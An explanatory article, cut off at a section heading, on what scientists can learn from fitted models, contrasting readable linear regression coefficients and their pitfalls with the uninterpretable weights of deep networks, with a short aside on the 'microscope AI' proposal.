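# Learning about nature from deep networks fitted to data, and why it is harder than with linear regression

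## What it means to learn about nature from a fitted model

Scientists often learn about nature by fitting a mathematical function to measurements and then studying the function. The classic choice is linear regression, which predicts an outcome by multiplying each measured quantity by a number, called a regression coefficient, and adding up the results. There are usually few coefficients, and each is the predicted change in the outcome when its quantity increases by one unit and the others stay the same. Many published findings consist of one such coefficient and its margin of error.

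Deep networks also make predictions, but from data that linear regression handles badly, such as images or protein sequences. They contain up to billions of adjustable numbers, and no single one has a meaning a scientist could report. Finding out what a network has learned from the data therefore takes other tools. These come from interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. Much of this field grew out of worries about whether networks are safe to use, but scientists now also use it to learn about the things the data came from, such as proteins, cells and planets.

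### Data, models and fitting

A dataset is a table of cases. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the cases are pupils at Portuguese schools. The table holds 32 attributes, including age, parents' education, and grades in Portuguese and mathematics on a scale from 0 to 20. A fictional researcher, Laura, wants to know how language skill relates to mathematical skill. She takes the maths grade as her outcome, the quantity to predict. The attributes she uses to predict it are the inputs.

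A model is a function that turns inputs into a predicted outcome. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, or usually weights if the model is a network. Fitting a model means setting its parameters so that its predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. Closeness is usually measured by squared error, which is the square of the gap between prediction and outcome, averaged over the cases. Laura's first model has one input, a pupil's Portuguese grade. It predicts a maths grade of 10.46 for a pupil with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55, and adds 0.77 for every point above that. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 runs from 0.63 to 0.91.

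A function with enough parameters can fit its data almost exactly, noise included, and still predict new cases badly. Analysts therefore set some cases aside before fitting and measure the error on these held-out data. When Laura replaces her line with a small deep network, the squared error on held-out pupils falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so the typical error falls from 4 grade points to about 3. The comparison slightly favors the network, because it also gets all the other inputs. Still, scientists come to use networks in roughly this way, and they get better predictions but lose the readable coefficient.

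A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function (a common one replaces negative values with zero), and sends the results to the next layer. Without the non-linear function, the chain would reduce to a single weighted sum, as in linear regression. In *Visualizing Representations*, Chris Olah (2015) explains the role of middle layers using two curves on a plane that no straight line can separate. A network with no middle layers fails because it can only draw a straight line, but middle layers bend the plane so that a straight line can separate the curves.

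The list of numbers a layer uses to encode an input is called a representation. Olah shows the same effect with images of handwritten digits, which enter the network as 784 numbers each. In this raw form, the different digits are mixed together. One layer later they are much further apart, because fitting has pushed the network towards a representation that makes them easy to distinguish.

### From nature to a claim

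Getting from a natural process to a scientific claim about it takes four steps. Researchers first collect data by sampling and measuring the process, then fit a model to the data. Next they describe the model, for instance by working out which inputs matter or what its inner layers encode. Finally, they take that description as a claim about nature. Describing a linear regression only requires reading off the coefficient, but describing a deep network is a research project, and it can fail even when the other steps succeed.

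Some problems come from the data. A sample may leave out whole kinds of cases, and instruments can introduce artefacts, which are patterns produced by the measurement rather than the phenomenon. A network fits artefacts as readily as real patterns. Thin coverage is a milder problem, but it still makes any curve Laura draws below a Portuguese score of 8 close to guesswork, because very few of her pupils scored that low. The inputs may also lack information that determines the outcome. Even the best possible model then makes errors, and statisticians call the unavoidable part the Bayes error. Laura therefore can't tell from a large error on held-out data alone whether the model is bad or the inputs are uninformative.

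Fitting a model introduces error because a finite dataset can't determine exactly which model is best. Laura gets different curves from networks that predict about equally well. When Freiesleben and colleagues put error bands around her curve, most of the width came from this "model error". Much less came from "estimation error", which arises because she can evaluate the model on only a limited number of cases. The bands are probably too narrow. They were computed by resampling the same pupils, which can understate the variation, and they assume that the fitting method is right on average, which nobody can test.

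A description of a fitted model is faithful if it reflects how the model actually works. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that an explanation can be convincing but false. One of their examples is attention scores, which some language networks use to weight the information at each position in a text before adding it up. Researchers took a high score to mean that the word at that position was important. But earlier parts of these networks have already mixed information between positions, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the word there is important.

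A description of a model can also be faithful but useless to a scientist. Someone auditing a model for faults may reasonably ask what it predicts for a pupil with a combination of attributes that no real pupil has. The answer is true of the model but doesn't describe anything in a real school. Freiesleben and colleagues think much of the confusion in interpretability comes from mixing up auditing a model with learning about the world from it. That seems right, and it explains why a method can be good for the first and bad for the second.

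Even a faithful and relevant description is only a statement about the model until somebody checks it against the world. Madsen and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where researchers use importance scores to find stretches of a genome that seem responsible for some behaviour, such as producing a protein. The scores do not guarantee that the connection exists, but they give biologists a hypothesis to test in the laboratory. Because the experiment will follow anyway, a wrong hypothesis wastes only some time and money. A wrong description can go undetected for much longer when no experiment is possible.

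### What a perfect model would contain

Suppose that fitting worked perfectly and the data were unlimited. It is possible to say exactly what the model would then be. Take all the cases that share the same inputs $x$, and let the model predict a single number $c$ for them. Their outcomes $Y$ still vary, and the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E[(Y-c)^2 \mid X=x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X=x) + (E[Y \mid X=x]-c)^2$$

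The first part is the spread of the outcomes among those cases, which is the Bayes error from above and doesn't depend on $c$. The second part is zero when $c$ equals the average outcome, and positive otherwise. So the optimal predictor, the function with the lowest expected squared error, is the average outcome given the inputs. If three pupils with identical inputs have maths grades of 8, 10 and 15, the best prediction for them is 11, with an average squared error of about 8.7. Predicting 10 would raise the error to about 9.7.

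The measure of error determines which property of the data the model approximates. Minimising the absolute gap gives the median, which for those three pupils is 10. In classification, where the outcome is a category, minimising the number of wrong answers gives the most probable category, and another common measure gives the full set of probabilities.

A network can be informative as a whole even though its individual weights are not, because a network that predicts nearly as well as possible approximates a definite property of the population behind the data. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a fitted model can help with a question only if the optimal predictor, together with knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, would be enough to compute the answer. Laura's question meets this condition. She wants the average maths grade for each Portuguese grade, while her network predicts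 from all the inputs at once, but she can average its predictions over the pupils with a given Portuguese grade. This works because a properly weighted average of the averages for smaller groups is the overall average. The resulting curve rises strongly only between Portuguese grades of about 8 and 17, which her straight line could not have shown. Outside this range, though, the error bands are so wide that the flat ends may not be real.

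No amount of data or network depth will show Laura the effect of an intervention. The average outcome given the inputs describes which values occur together in the population that supplied the data. A falling barometer goes with an approaching storm, so a good storm predictor will use the barometer, but forcing the needle down will not bring rain. Laura cannot learn from her curve whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise maths grades. It might, or the whole association might come from a confounder, a variable that affects grades in both subjects, such as having a quiet place to study. Freiesleben and colleagues place these questions on the "ladder of causation" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association is on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions are on the next, and questions about what would have happened to a particular pupil had things gone differently are on the top.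 A model fitted to predict outcomes from observations stays on the lowest rung, even if its predictions are optimal.

There are exceptions, but they all depend on facts from outside the model. If the school had assigned tutoring by lottery, a difference in grades between the tutored students and the rest would reflect an effect of tutoring, apart from chance variation. Without a lottery, the association can still equal the effect if the other inputs include enough of the common causes of tutoring and grades, and none of the consequences of tutoring. Pearl's "backdoor criterion" makes this condition precise. Whether it holds depends on facts about schools and families that Laura can't learn by examining her network.

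### Microscope AI

The idea of studying a network to learn about its data goes back at least to a 2015 essay by Olah. He compared a network to a telescope. Astronomers learn something about the telescope by using it, but the remarkable part is what they learn about the stars. He thought that understanding a model "has to imply understanding the data it works on". In one of his examples, a network that translated English into French, the representation of a sentence depended mostly on its first word, which is a fact about the network. Another example taught him something about the data. A map of Wikipedia, drawn from a network's representations of its articles, had a huge region for sport, which surprised him until he realised that athletes, teams, stadiums and tournaments all get their own articles. The size of that region reflects what people write articles about and doesn't measure how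 much of human life is sport.

Microscope AI is a proposal to train a network to predict a body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and let people act on that knowledge. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), which Olah endorsed as pretty accurate, brought the proposal to a wider audience. Olah credits the name to Nick Cammarata. Hubinger gives the example of Google Translate, which most people use for its translations, whereas a microscope would give access to all the knowledge of languages implicit in the system.

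The motive for the proposal was safety. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, systems that choose and carry out actions, because an agent with the wrong goals can do harm directly. When a network is used as a microscope, people learn from it without letting it act. In 2020 Hubinger restated the proposal with an extra condition, that people should also use the tools to verify that the network is only predicting and is not searching for ways to reach some goal. He was unsure whether prediction can be separated from search in this way, because a model of the world good enough to work out the best action for somebody in a given situation probably has to contain some kind of search already.

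The main doubt about microscopes is that agents will outcompete them. A system that acts is usually more useful than one that somebody must first study, so developers have a strong incentive to build agents. Olah also thought microscopes unlikely to be competitive, and placed most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability, such as checking systems for faults before release. Hubinger thought microscopes might be enough for a while if the leading group of developers were far ahead of the next. This is a serious objection to microscope AI as a plan for making AI safe, but it matters little to a biologist who wants to know what a network has learned from protein sequences and has no plans to build an agent.

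*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, some thirty researchers in all, treats microscope AI as a method of discovery in its own right. They define it as training a network to model a dataset and then using interpretability to gain insight into the predictors it has found, some of which may be new. They contrast this with older methods, which typically assume linear relations and depend on what people already expect to find. They also see a reason for optimism when a network outperforms the tools people have designed in a field, since this suggests that it represents something about the world that people do not yet know. That inference is reasonable, but the network may instead combine many weak signals that specialists know about individually, or exploit an artefact. Sharkey and colleagues say that few scientists can currently use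 the method, because it takes expertise in machine learning, in interpretability and in the subject itself. Some groups have all three. For example, AMIR Lab's *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* (2026) describes work at Georgia Tech that traces the computations inside protein models to find functional sites.

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) raises a more recent objection, to the discovery itself. It argues that interpretability explains the model, not the world, and that training a network for prediction gives no particular reason to expect its knowledge to be organised the way nature is. The evidence it cites is mixed. Researchers have found features in protein models that match known binding sites. But in models of single cells, the internal patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which, and networks that accurately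 predicted the orbits of planets had not learned Newton's mechanics. The paper concludes that explanatory structure has to be introduced during training because it cannot simply be extracted afterwards.

How serious a problem this is depends on what the analyst wants to learn. The argument from the optimal predictor applies to the relation between a network's inputs and outputs, however the network computes it. A description of how predicted positions depend on earlier ones can therefore be accurate even if nothing inside the network represents the law of gravity. But the argument does not guarantee that an analyst who looks inside the network will find the law, because two networks that make the same predictions in different ways have the same squared error.

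## What a regression coefficient says, and when it misleads

A linear regression predicts an outcome $y$ from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_p$ with the formula

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_px_p$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. The intercept $b_0$ is the prediction when all the inputs are zero, and the other $b$'s are the regression coefficients. If two cases differ by one unit in $x_1$ and in nothing else, their predictions differ by $b_1$, and nobody has to intervene in anything to make that comparison.

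### Least squares and the margin of error

Analysts usually set the coefficients by least squares, which means choosing the values with the lowest squared error on the data at hand. With one input, the answer is

$$b_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The covariance on top is positive if high values of $x$ tend to go with high values of $y$, and negative if they tend to go with low ones. With several inputs, their variances and covariances form a square table, the covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$. Dividing by the variance then becomes multiplying by the inverse of this matrix:

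$$b = \Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$$

The inverse exists only if no input equals a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. Suppose Laura, the fictional researcher with the school grades, included the mother's years of schooling, the father's, and the total of the two. She could then change the three coefficients together without changing any prediction, so no single set would be best. The same thing happens whenever there are at least as many inputs as cases, which is common in genetics. Otherwise, there is exactly one best set, and everyone who fits the same inputs to the same data will find it.

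Freiesleben and colleagues write Laura's one-input model as

$$\text{predicted maths grade} = 10.46 + 0.77 \times (\text{Portuguese grade} - 12.55)$$

A pupil with 15 in Portuguese has a predicted maths grade of 12.35, and a pupil with 10 has 8.50. Subtracting the average Portuguese grade doesn't change the slope, but it makes the intercept more useful. The intercept is then the predicted maths grade of a pupil with an average Portuguese grade, instead of a pupil with zero.

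Another sample of pupils would have given a somewhat different slope. The standard error is the typical size of this variation from sample to sample, and for the coefficient of input $j$ it is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(b_j) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}\; s_j} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-R_j^2}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical distance of the outcomes from the model, $n$ is the number of cases and $s_j$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the input. $R_j^2$ is the share of that input's variance that the other inputs can predict, which is zero if there are no others. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Laura's interval of 0.63 to 0.91 implies a standard error of about 0.07, and she would need four times as many pupils to halve it.

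If the model's assumptions hold, 95% of samples will produce an interval that contains the true slope. The assumptions are that average maths grades lie on a straight line, that the scatter around the line is equally large and roughly normal (bell-shaped) at every Portuguese grade, and that the pupils are independent of each other. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, complained that researchers had published hundreds, perhaps thousands, of articles claiming proof of something because a coefficient was significant at the 5% level, meaning roughly that its 95% interval excluded zero. Few of these researchers had asked whether a linear model could have produced their data. One famous analysis treated a significant coefficient for gender, in a regression with 25 other variables, as evidence of sex discrimination in a university's faculty salaries. But the data covered the entire faculty,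 so it wasn't even clear what larger population the margin of error applied to.

### A missing input

Suppose that maths grades depend on both Portuguese skill $x$ and weekly hours of study $z$:

$$y = b_0 + b_1x + b_2z + e$$

where $e$ is scatter unrelated to either. Laura has no record of study hours and leaves them out. If pupils study $d$ more hours on average for every extra point in Portuguese, then the slope she gets will approach

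$$b_1 + b_2d$$

as her sample grows. The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if the missing variable doesn't matter for the outcome or has no linear relation to the input.

Invented numbers show how large the bias can be. Suppose that among pupils who study equally long, each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.47 more points in maths. Suppose also that each hour of study adds 0.5 maths points, and that pupils study 0.6 hours more for each extra point in Portuguese. Laura's slope will then be 0.47 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.77. Her confidence interval excludes 0.47 and does not account for this bias. It accounts only for chance in the choice of pupils, so a larger sample would make her more certain of 0.77.

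The slope of 0.77 would still correctly describe the school, because pupils who score one point higher in Portuguese would score 0.77 points higher in maths on average. It would be wrong only as an estimate of something else, such as the slope among pupils with equal study time. If the two terms have opposite signs, the bias can also hide an association or reverse it.

*Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, an analysis of 2,963,888 births in California between 2007 and 2012, provides an example with real data. One of its estimates was the risk ratio for alcohol abuse, which is the risk of a preterm birth with alcohol abuse in pregnancy divided by the risk without it. The ratio fell by 23% when the researchers added drug abuse to the model, because part of the apparent effect of alcohol abuse was associated with drug abuse. They used a different kind of regression, for which the formula above isn't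 exact, but the mechanism is the same.

### Inputs that move together

Adding an input that closely resembles another makes the estimates of both coefficients less precise. Suppose Laura adds last term's Portuguese grade, and its correlation with the current one is 0.95. (A correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.) Last term's grade then predicts about 90% of the variance in the current grade, and the last factor in the standard error rises from 1 to 3.2. If the scatter stays about the same, an interval of plus or minus 0.14 becomes one of plus or minus 0.45. Both coefficients might be near 0.4, with intervals that include zero. A hasty reader would wrongly conclude that neither grade matters, although together they predict as well as before.

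The data determine the sum of these two coefficients well, but not how to divide it between them. If the two grades were identical, coefficients of 0.77 and 0 would predict exactly as well as 5 and −4.23. When the grades are nearly identical, one pair of coefficients fits best, but replacing a few pupils could change that pair a lot.

The wide intervals at least make this problem visible. It gets worse when analysts drop one of the two inputs and report the other as the one that matters. Which input they keep may depend on chance, and Breiman pointed out that there are often many models with different inputs and nearly the same error.

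### An input that cancels noise

A coefficient can be large, precise and part of a perfect prediction even though its input has nothing to do with the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat. Another picks up the disturbance alone:

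$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Subtracting the second input from the first recovers the signal, $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so the best coefficients are 1 and −1. A researcher who uses the size of the coefficients to locate the brain signal will conclude that it is equally strong at both sensors, but there is none at sensor 2. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor.

The least-squares formula gives the same answer. Let the signal have variance 1 and the disturbance variance 4, with no correlation between them. Then

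$$\Sigma_x = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x,s) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,s) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Sensor 1 alone accounts for a fifth of the signal's variance, sensor 2 alone for none of it, and both together for all of it. Sensor 2's coefficient of −1 is correct in the strict sense that, among moments with the same reading at sensor 1, those with a higher reading at sensor 2 have a weaker signal. It is a mistake to read the coefficient as describing the relationship between sensor 2 alone and the signal.

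An uninformative input can even get the larger coefficient. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two experimental conditions differ only in the average reading at sensor 1, and the noise at the two sensors is correlated. The best linear classifier gives sensor 2 twice the weight of sensor 1.

Their correction turns the weights into what they call an activation pattern, which describes how strongly the extracted signal shows up at each sensor. For a single output, one multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs and divides by the variance of the model's output $\hat{s}$:

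$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x b}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

In the heartbeat example, this correctly gives $5 - 4 = 1$ for sensor 1 and $4 - 4 = 0$ for sensor 2. The numerator is the covariance of each input with the model's output. Weights and patterns are proportional if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is almost never true of brain recordings.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors, in which a strong disturbance partly overlapped with a weak signal. They fitted classifiers and compared the weights with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 for a plain classifier, and 0.65 and 0.76 for two versions that penalise large weights, a common way to make models more stable. After the correction, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. All the classifiers had put large weights on a corner of the sensor grid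 that contained no signal, consistently enough that a significance test would have found those weights significant.

The correction is now common in brain research. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applied it to recordings of the brain's magnetic field, using the software toolbox MNE-Python.

For ordinary least squares, the correction gives the covariance of each input with the outcome, up to a constant factor, because substituting the least-squares solution into the formula cancels $\Sigma_x$. Laura could have computed these covariances one input at a time, without a regression. Combining the inputs improves the prediction but adds no information about where the signal is.

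Looking at inputs one at a time can mislead too. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* discusses a classic example in which half of the treated patients die and half of the untreated. The treatment has no correlation with death, so its activation pattern would be zero. But 56% of the patients of one sex die and 40% of the other, and the treated group contains more of the sex with the higher death rate. Within each sex, the death rate is about 4 percentage points lower for treated patients, and a regression that includes sex gives the treatment a coefficient reflecting this difference. Like the heartbeat sensor, the treatment has zero correlation with the outcome but a non-zero coefficient. It takes knowledge of medicine or of sensors to see that the treatment's coefficient may be a finding, while the sensor's is a by-product of removing noise.

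### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe their participants in Table 1 and list regression coefficients in Table 2. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes a common error in reading the second table. Readers tend to interpret every coefficient as the effect of its variable, because the model adjusts each one for the other variables. Even when the model includes the right inputs for estimating one variable's effect, the other coefficients usually can't be interpreted this way.

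Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. The researchers include age and smoking as inputs because each may affect both infection and stroke. If these are the only common causes and the model has the right form, the coefficient for HIV reflects the whole effect of infection on the risk of stroke. But if smoking makes infection more likely, some of its effect on stroke passes through HIV. The model holds HIV fixed, so the coefficient for smoking covers only the remainder, called the direct effect. The coefficient for age leaves out still more, namely everything that passes through smoking or HIV.

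The problem gets worse if something unmeasured, say chronic stress, leads people to smoke and also causes strokes. The coefficient for HIV is still unbiased, because stress is related to infection only through smoking, which the model includes. But the coefficient for smoking now has omitted-variable bias, and so does the one for age, for a less obvious reason. If people smoke more as they get older, a young heavy smoker is more likely to be under stress than an old one, whose age already helps to explain the habit. Comparing people of different ages who smoke the same amount therefore also means comparing people with different levels of stress. Adding smoking to the model created this bias in the age coefficient, so it isn't safe to include every available input.

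The data on California births illustrate the size of the error. The model was meant to estimate how preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy with high blood pressure, affects preterm birth, but it also included a coefficient for having had an earlier preterm birth. That estimate rose by 10% when the researchers fitted a separate model to capture the total effect. The estimate for the mother's education hardly changed. So the error is not always large, but readers cannot tell from the table which coefficients are close to the total effects.

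Westreich and Greenland recommend fitting a separate model for each effect of interest, or at least stating which kind of effect each number represents. According to *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial for the causal-diagram tool DAGitty, usually at most one coefficient in a model can count as a total effect. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, describes the other coefficients as not worth reporting.

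Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, are more lenient. They found the fallacy still widespread, but they would keep the full table if researchers present the numbers as associations within one particular model. Such tables were useful early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors knew little about who would become severely ill. This seems the better policy for exploratory research, because a coefficient that doesn't measure an effect can still suggest what to study next.

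### The hepatitis data

The mistakes so far can all occur when the model fits well, but Breiman was more worried about models that fit badly. He divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the larger one, 98% by his estimate, assume a formula for how nature produces the data, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. The rest treat nature's mechanism as unknown, look for the algorithm that predicts best, and judge it by its errors on new cases. Breiman objected that the majority's conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and may be false of nature if the model imitates nature poorly. He did not trust the usual tests of fit to reveal this problem. When he simulated data with seven inputs and a controllable amount of non-linearity, the tests did not reject a linear model until the non-linearity was extreme.

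His main example is a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died, with 19 variables for each. He first fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, here of death. Analysts commonly rank the inputs of such a model by dividing each coefficient by its standard error. By this measure, variables 7 and 11 were the most important. He then fitted a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on each patient. To rank its inputs, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time and recorded how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17 came out far ahead. The error rates on patients left out of the fitting show which ranking to trust:

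| Prediction method | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 only | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, variable 12 only | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression, variable 17 only | 19.3% |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% |
| Random forest, variable 12 or variable 17 only | 14.3% |

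With all its variables, the logistic regression made about 27 mistakes per 155 patients, only five fewer than always predicting survival. With only the two variables it ranked highest, it made more mistakes than always predicting survival. Without a check on new patients, a doctor would have had no reason to doubt the ranking.

Variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated, and the forest needed only one of them. This also explained why an earlier selection of variables had been unstable. An earlier analyst had named four important variables, including number 12. When the statisticians Diaconis and Efron repeated a similar selection on 500 random resamples of the patients, none of the four appeared in more than 60% of the resulting selections. They concluded that nobody should take the selection too seriously. Breiman noticed that a selection containing either 12 or 17 didn't need the other,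 so neither could appear very often. Seven of the ten selections that Diaconis and Efron printed included one or the other.

He took the example as evidence that more accurate models give more reliable information about nature, and that algorithms such as forests are often more accurate. The example supports the first conclusion well, at least as a warning against interpreting a model that barely predicts, but it is weaker support for the second. Variable 12 had an almost linear relation to the forest's predicted probability of death, and a logistic regression with that variable alone beat the one with all 19, so the straight-line form can't have been the whole problem. There were also too many coefficients for so few deaths. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo describe a rough check on stability, which divides the number of patients in the rarer outcome group by the number of parameters. By rule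 of thumb, the result should be at least 10 or 20. Here, with 32 deaths and 19 coefficients, it is 1.7.

Hooker and Mentch (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, find the division between the two cultures much harder to see twenty years later, largely because statisticians have adopted algorithmic methods and worked out some of the theory behind them, especially for random forests.

### What regression does provide

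Freiesleben and colleagues call a model "elementwise representational" if each of its variables, relations and parameters represents something in the phenomenon. Laura's regression qualifies, because its input represents a pupil's grade and its slope represents the strength of an association between two grades. She can add another input and still say what every number in the larger model represents, as long as she remembers that the meaning of the old slope has changed. Another researcher who uses the same data and inputs will get exactly the same slope, and the standard error estimates how much it would vary if the data came from other pupils.

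This exactness also helps when a coefficient misleads. Suppose a colleague objects that study time, which Laura did not record, might account for her entire slope of 0.77. The formula for omitted-variable bias shows how large the effect of study time would have to be. If pupils study 0.6 hours more a week for each extra point in Portuguese, each weekly hour of study would have to add about 1.3 points in maths. Teachers may have a view on whether that is plausible, and Laura could check by asking pupils how long they study.

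## Why the weights of a deep network cannot be read like coefficients

Everyone who fits Laura's straight line to the same grades will get a slope of 0.77, but fitting a network doesn't give a single answer. It usually starts from small random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to lower the error, so two researchers with the same data and the same design end up with different weights. Part of the difference is harmless, because different weights can give exactly the same predictions. The rest can lead the two networks to make different predictions about the same pupils.

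### One function, many sets of weights

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the harmless part. A hidden unit, or neuron, multiplies its input by an incoming weight, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies the unit's output by an outgoing weight and adds it to the prediction. Let $x$ be a pupil's Portuguese grade and $f(x)$ the predicted maths grade:

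$$f(x) = 7 + 0.8\max(0,\,x-8) - 0.8\max(0,\,x-17)$$

Up to a grade of 8, both units output zero and the prediction is 7. Between 8 and 17 only one unit is active, and each extra point in Portuguese adds 0.8. Above 17 the other unit cancels any further rise, so the prediction stays at 14.2. The numbers are invented, but the curve has roughly the same shape as the one Laura got from her real network.

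All four networks in this table compute that function. Each unit's entry lists its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight.

| Version | Unit A | Unit B | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −8, 0.8 | 1, −17, −0.8 | 7 |
| Swapped | 1, −17, −0.8 | 1, −8, 0.8 | 7 |
| Rescaled | 10, −80, 0.08 | 1, −17, −0.8 | 7 |
| Mirrored | −1, 8, 0.8 | −1, 17, −0.8 | 14.2 |

All of these networks predict 10.2 for a pupil with 12 in Portuguese. Swapping the units changes nothing because the order of a sum doesn't matter. Rescaling works because $\max(0, 10z) = 10\max(0, z)$, so dividing the outgoing weight by ten undoes multiplying the incoming weight and bias by ten, and the same is true of any positive factor. The mirrored version relies on the identity $\max(0,z) = z + \max(0,-z)$, and the linear terms left over happen to cancel here, apart from a constant of 7.2. Anyone who read the incoming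 weights as coefficients would conclude that a higher Portuguese grade raises the prediction in the original network and lowers it in the mirrored one.

The units in a layer of $n$ units can be put in $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ orders, because any of the $n$ can come first, any of the remaining $n-1$ can come next, and so on. Two units have 2 orders, ten have 3,628,800, and a hundred have about $9 \times 10^{157}$. With several layers, the total is the product of the numbers for each layer. Rescaling the weights adds infinitely many more versions of the network.

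So it makes no sense to average weights across networks the way one might average a slope across samples. The average of the original and swapped networks has two identical units, each with an outgoing weight of zero, so it predicts 7 for every pupil. A standard error for a single weight would be meaningless for the same reason. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) showed that researchers can sometimes undo the swapping. They reordered the units of one image classifier to match those of another, fitted separately. For sufficiently wide networks on a simple task, a network with the averaged weights then performed about as well as the originals.

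### Parts that stand for nothing

Laura could also agree on a convention with her colleagues, such as scaling every incoming weight to 1 and sorting the units by bias. The toy network would then be quite readable, since its biases are the grades at which the curve bends. That is possible only because it has one input and one hidden layer. Her real network takes all the pupils' attributes and passes them through three layers:

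$$\hat{m}(x) = \sigma_3(W_3\,\sigma_2(W_2\,\sigma_1(W_1x+b_1)+b_2)+b_3)$$

The $W$'s are tables of weights, the $b$'s are biases and the $\sigma$'s are the non-linear functions. To find how a small increase in one input changes the prediction, she would have to follow every path from that input to the output, multiply the weights along each path and add up the results, counting only paths whose units are all active. If the first two layers had 50 units each, every input would have 2,500 paths, and the active ones would change from pupil to pupil. A large weight in the first layer might therefore raise the prediction, lower it or do nothing, depending on all the other weights, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out.

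This is why they say that networks, unlike Laura's regression, are not elementwise representational. One of their examples of a model that is elementwise representational is Newton's account of two bodies attracting each other. Scientists build such models by hand from what they already know, and when a part turns out to have no meaning, they try to interpret it or remove it. In a network, the inputs still stand for attributes of pupils, but nobody chose the weights to stand for anything. Researchers choose the non-linear function by current custom, and the number of layers by rules of thumb and by testing what predicts well. Some fitting methods even work against any match between units and things in the world. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during fitting so that the network can't depend heavily on any one of them.

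Laura's squared error fell from 16.0 to 8.9, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the network and how much from its extra inputs. A regression with all the inputs would have been the fair comparison, and it might have achieved much of the same improvement with readable coefficients. Freiesleben and colleagues use her question to illustrate what happens when a problem requires machine learning, without claiming that hers does.

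### Several things in one unit

Single units, like single weights, are often hard to interpret on their own, because networks generally use distributed representations, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. A computer screen encodes colours in a similar way. It has red, green and blue lamps but no yellow one, and it shows yellow by lighting red and green together. The red lamp is lit for tomatoes, lemons and snow, so someone who studied only that lamp could not tell which of these colours the screen was showing.

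Superposition is a more extreme possibility, in which a network encodes more features than it has units by letting unrelated features share them. Suppose that two numbers in a representation have to encode three features, each with its own pair of values:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Suppose a network stores three features in two numbers, representing them by the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs are 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, a later layer multiplies the two stored numbers by that feature's pair of values and adds the products. When only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative values with zero gives the right answer. When the first two are present together, their readings are only 0.5 each. When all three are present, the arrows cancel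 and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together. With more numbers, a network can fit a great many arrows that are almost perpendicular, which makes the errors smaller. But an analyst who looks only at the first number will see it respond to all three features, even if the features are unrelated.

The best-known example of a polysemantic unit, one with several apparent meanings, is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Unit 55 in one of its middle layers responds to bees, the heads of cats and the bodies of cars. Freiesleben and colleagues add that when researchers alter a unit that seems to stand for a concept, the network's predictions often don't change as expected. They consider the study of single elements "a hopeless enterprise" and recommend treating the whole network as the representation of the phenomenon. Many interpretability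 researchers have instead trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

### The dispute over single neurons

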